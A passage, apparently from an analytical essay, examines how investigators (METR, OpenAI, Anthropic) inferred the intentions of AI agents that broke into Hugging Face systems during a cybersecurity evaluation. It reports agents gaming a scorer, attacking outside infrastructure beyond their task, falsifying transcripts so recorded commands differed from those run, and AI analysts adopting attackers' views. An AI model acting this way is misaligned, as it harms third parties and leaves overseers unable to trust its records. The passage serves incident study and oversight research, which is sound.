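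At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two motives, so OpenAI's account and METR's are compatible for most of them. When the classifier had to pick a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. An agent that reads the record of another attempt may be looking for a solution or for clues about how the scorer judged that attempt.

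Let q mean that the agents learn how the scorer works. The evidence supports I_a q for nearly all of the 100. Breaking into Hugging Face was then a means to q rather than a side effect, since the agents chose it for what they hoped to find there. But none of the motives METR lists suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face, and the agent that refused to restart machines tried to limit the harm.

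What an agent does after an attempt fails is also evidence of its aim. The agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was supposed to attack. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to stop. But this agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

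Other agents had no definite plan. One of the main coordinators hoped the stolen records might contain something new even if they held no solution, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. For such an agent, I_aφ may be true only when φ is something as vague as "we find something useful".

Many agents ran experiments that could end their own runs in order to give the others information. This suggests that they cared about more than their own scores, but some already believed that the scorer would reject them. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose. To distinguish concern for the group from indifference about a run they already expected to fail, an investigator would have to offer the same experiment to agents that still expected to pass.

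METR could not run such tests on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The investigation's scope also did not include whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident should cover this question.

In related preliminary tests with ExploitGym, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the software and system prompt of its public products. This suggests that breaking in was not an aim the model pursued under all instructions. But OpenAI changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which changes mattered, or whether the model then understood the rules better or gave them more weight.

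An agent's training can also suggest what it aimed at. OpenAI found that models had earned rewards for probing systems outside their tasks, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. This helps explain why an agent would try such methods when its task was impossible, but it doesn't establish what a particular agent intended at a particular step.

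### How far the transcripts can be trusted

All these conclusions about OpenAI's agents depend on transcripts that some of the agents had tried to falsify. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made the recorded command differ from the one that ran. These cases were small and obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

The agents could not use this kind of tampering to receive results that the transcript left out, so the record of their inputs still supports judgements about K_a. But if a recorded command never ran, an investigator can't use its transcript entry to evaluate [a]φ and would need an independent record from the system that received the command.

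The written reasoning seems to have been more reliable. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, and one assumed its thoughts might not be logged. METR looked for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. An agent that expects nobody to read its reasoning has less motive to disguise it, though it may still leave out what influenced it, as the models in the hint experiments did.

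The records can also have gaps. When the software reset the container (the isolated environment) in which an agent ran, recent parts of the agent's transcript and memory disappeared. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending, which makes it a real example of an agent without perfect recall.

There was also far too much text for people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had labelled a malicious change as harmless diagnostics, and the copy analysing it did not make clear that the label was deceptive. Charitable readings like this matter most for judgements about intention, which depend on how one interprets an agent's words.

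METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied. In a thread reposted by The Code, an investigator says that the team had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage, but that such investigations will probably get harder.

The results can depend heavily on the criteria. METR's classifier found interest in transcript tampering in at least 20% of agents under a narrow definition, and in about 50% under looser definitions that included some other ways of manipulating the scorer. METR's first search for deception missed all of the falsified commands.

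Anthropic's search was incomplete too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. According to noze, the initial review of 141,006 runs had left out some transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a filter for internet addresses to select 9.2 million, and had Claude read those again.

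### Watching the agent while it runs

Someone who monitors an agent during its run can collect evidence that later disappears. They can save its context before a reset and check facts about the live environment, such as whether a target really belongs to an outside company. They can also record the model's activations as it computes them. If nobody records them, recovering them later requires an exact replay, which may no longer be possible.

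A monitor can also intervene by giving the agent information during the run. If a monitor had told Opus 4.7 that its target was a real company that had not agreed to the attack, and the model had continued, that would have been much clearer evidence that it knowingly broke a rule. If it had stopped, that would have suggested that its earlier behaviour depended on a misunderstanding. Someone can later rerun the task and give a copy of the model the same message, but this can't establish what the model would have done in the original run, especially if the copy's choices vary between attempts.

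However, monitoring an agent can change its behaviour. An agent that expects a person to read its reasoning may write more carefully. Monitors also have less information than later investigators, who can compare many transcripts and know which events turned out to matter. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it recognise the relevant kinds of behaviour in later reviews.

Monitoring also produces evidence about what the people in charge knew. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an internal system as an improvised message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the system offline on 5 July after a second alert and resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days later on a system with new restrictions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for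 incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. The records of those alerts help to show what different people at the company knew before the attack, which the agents' own transcripts could not show.
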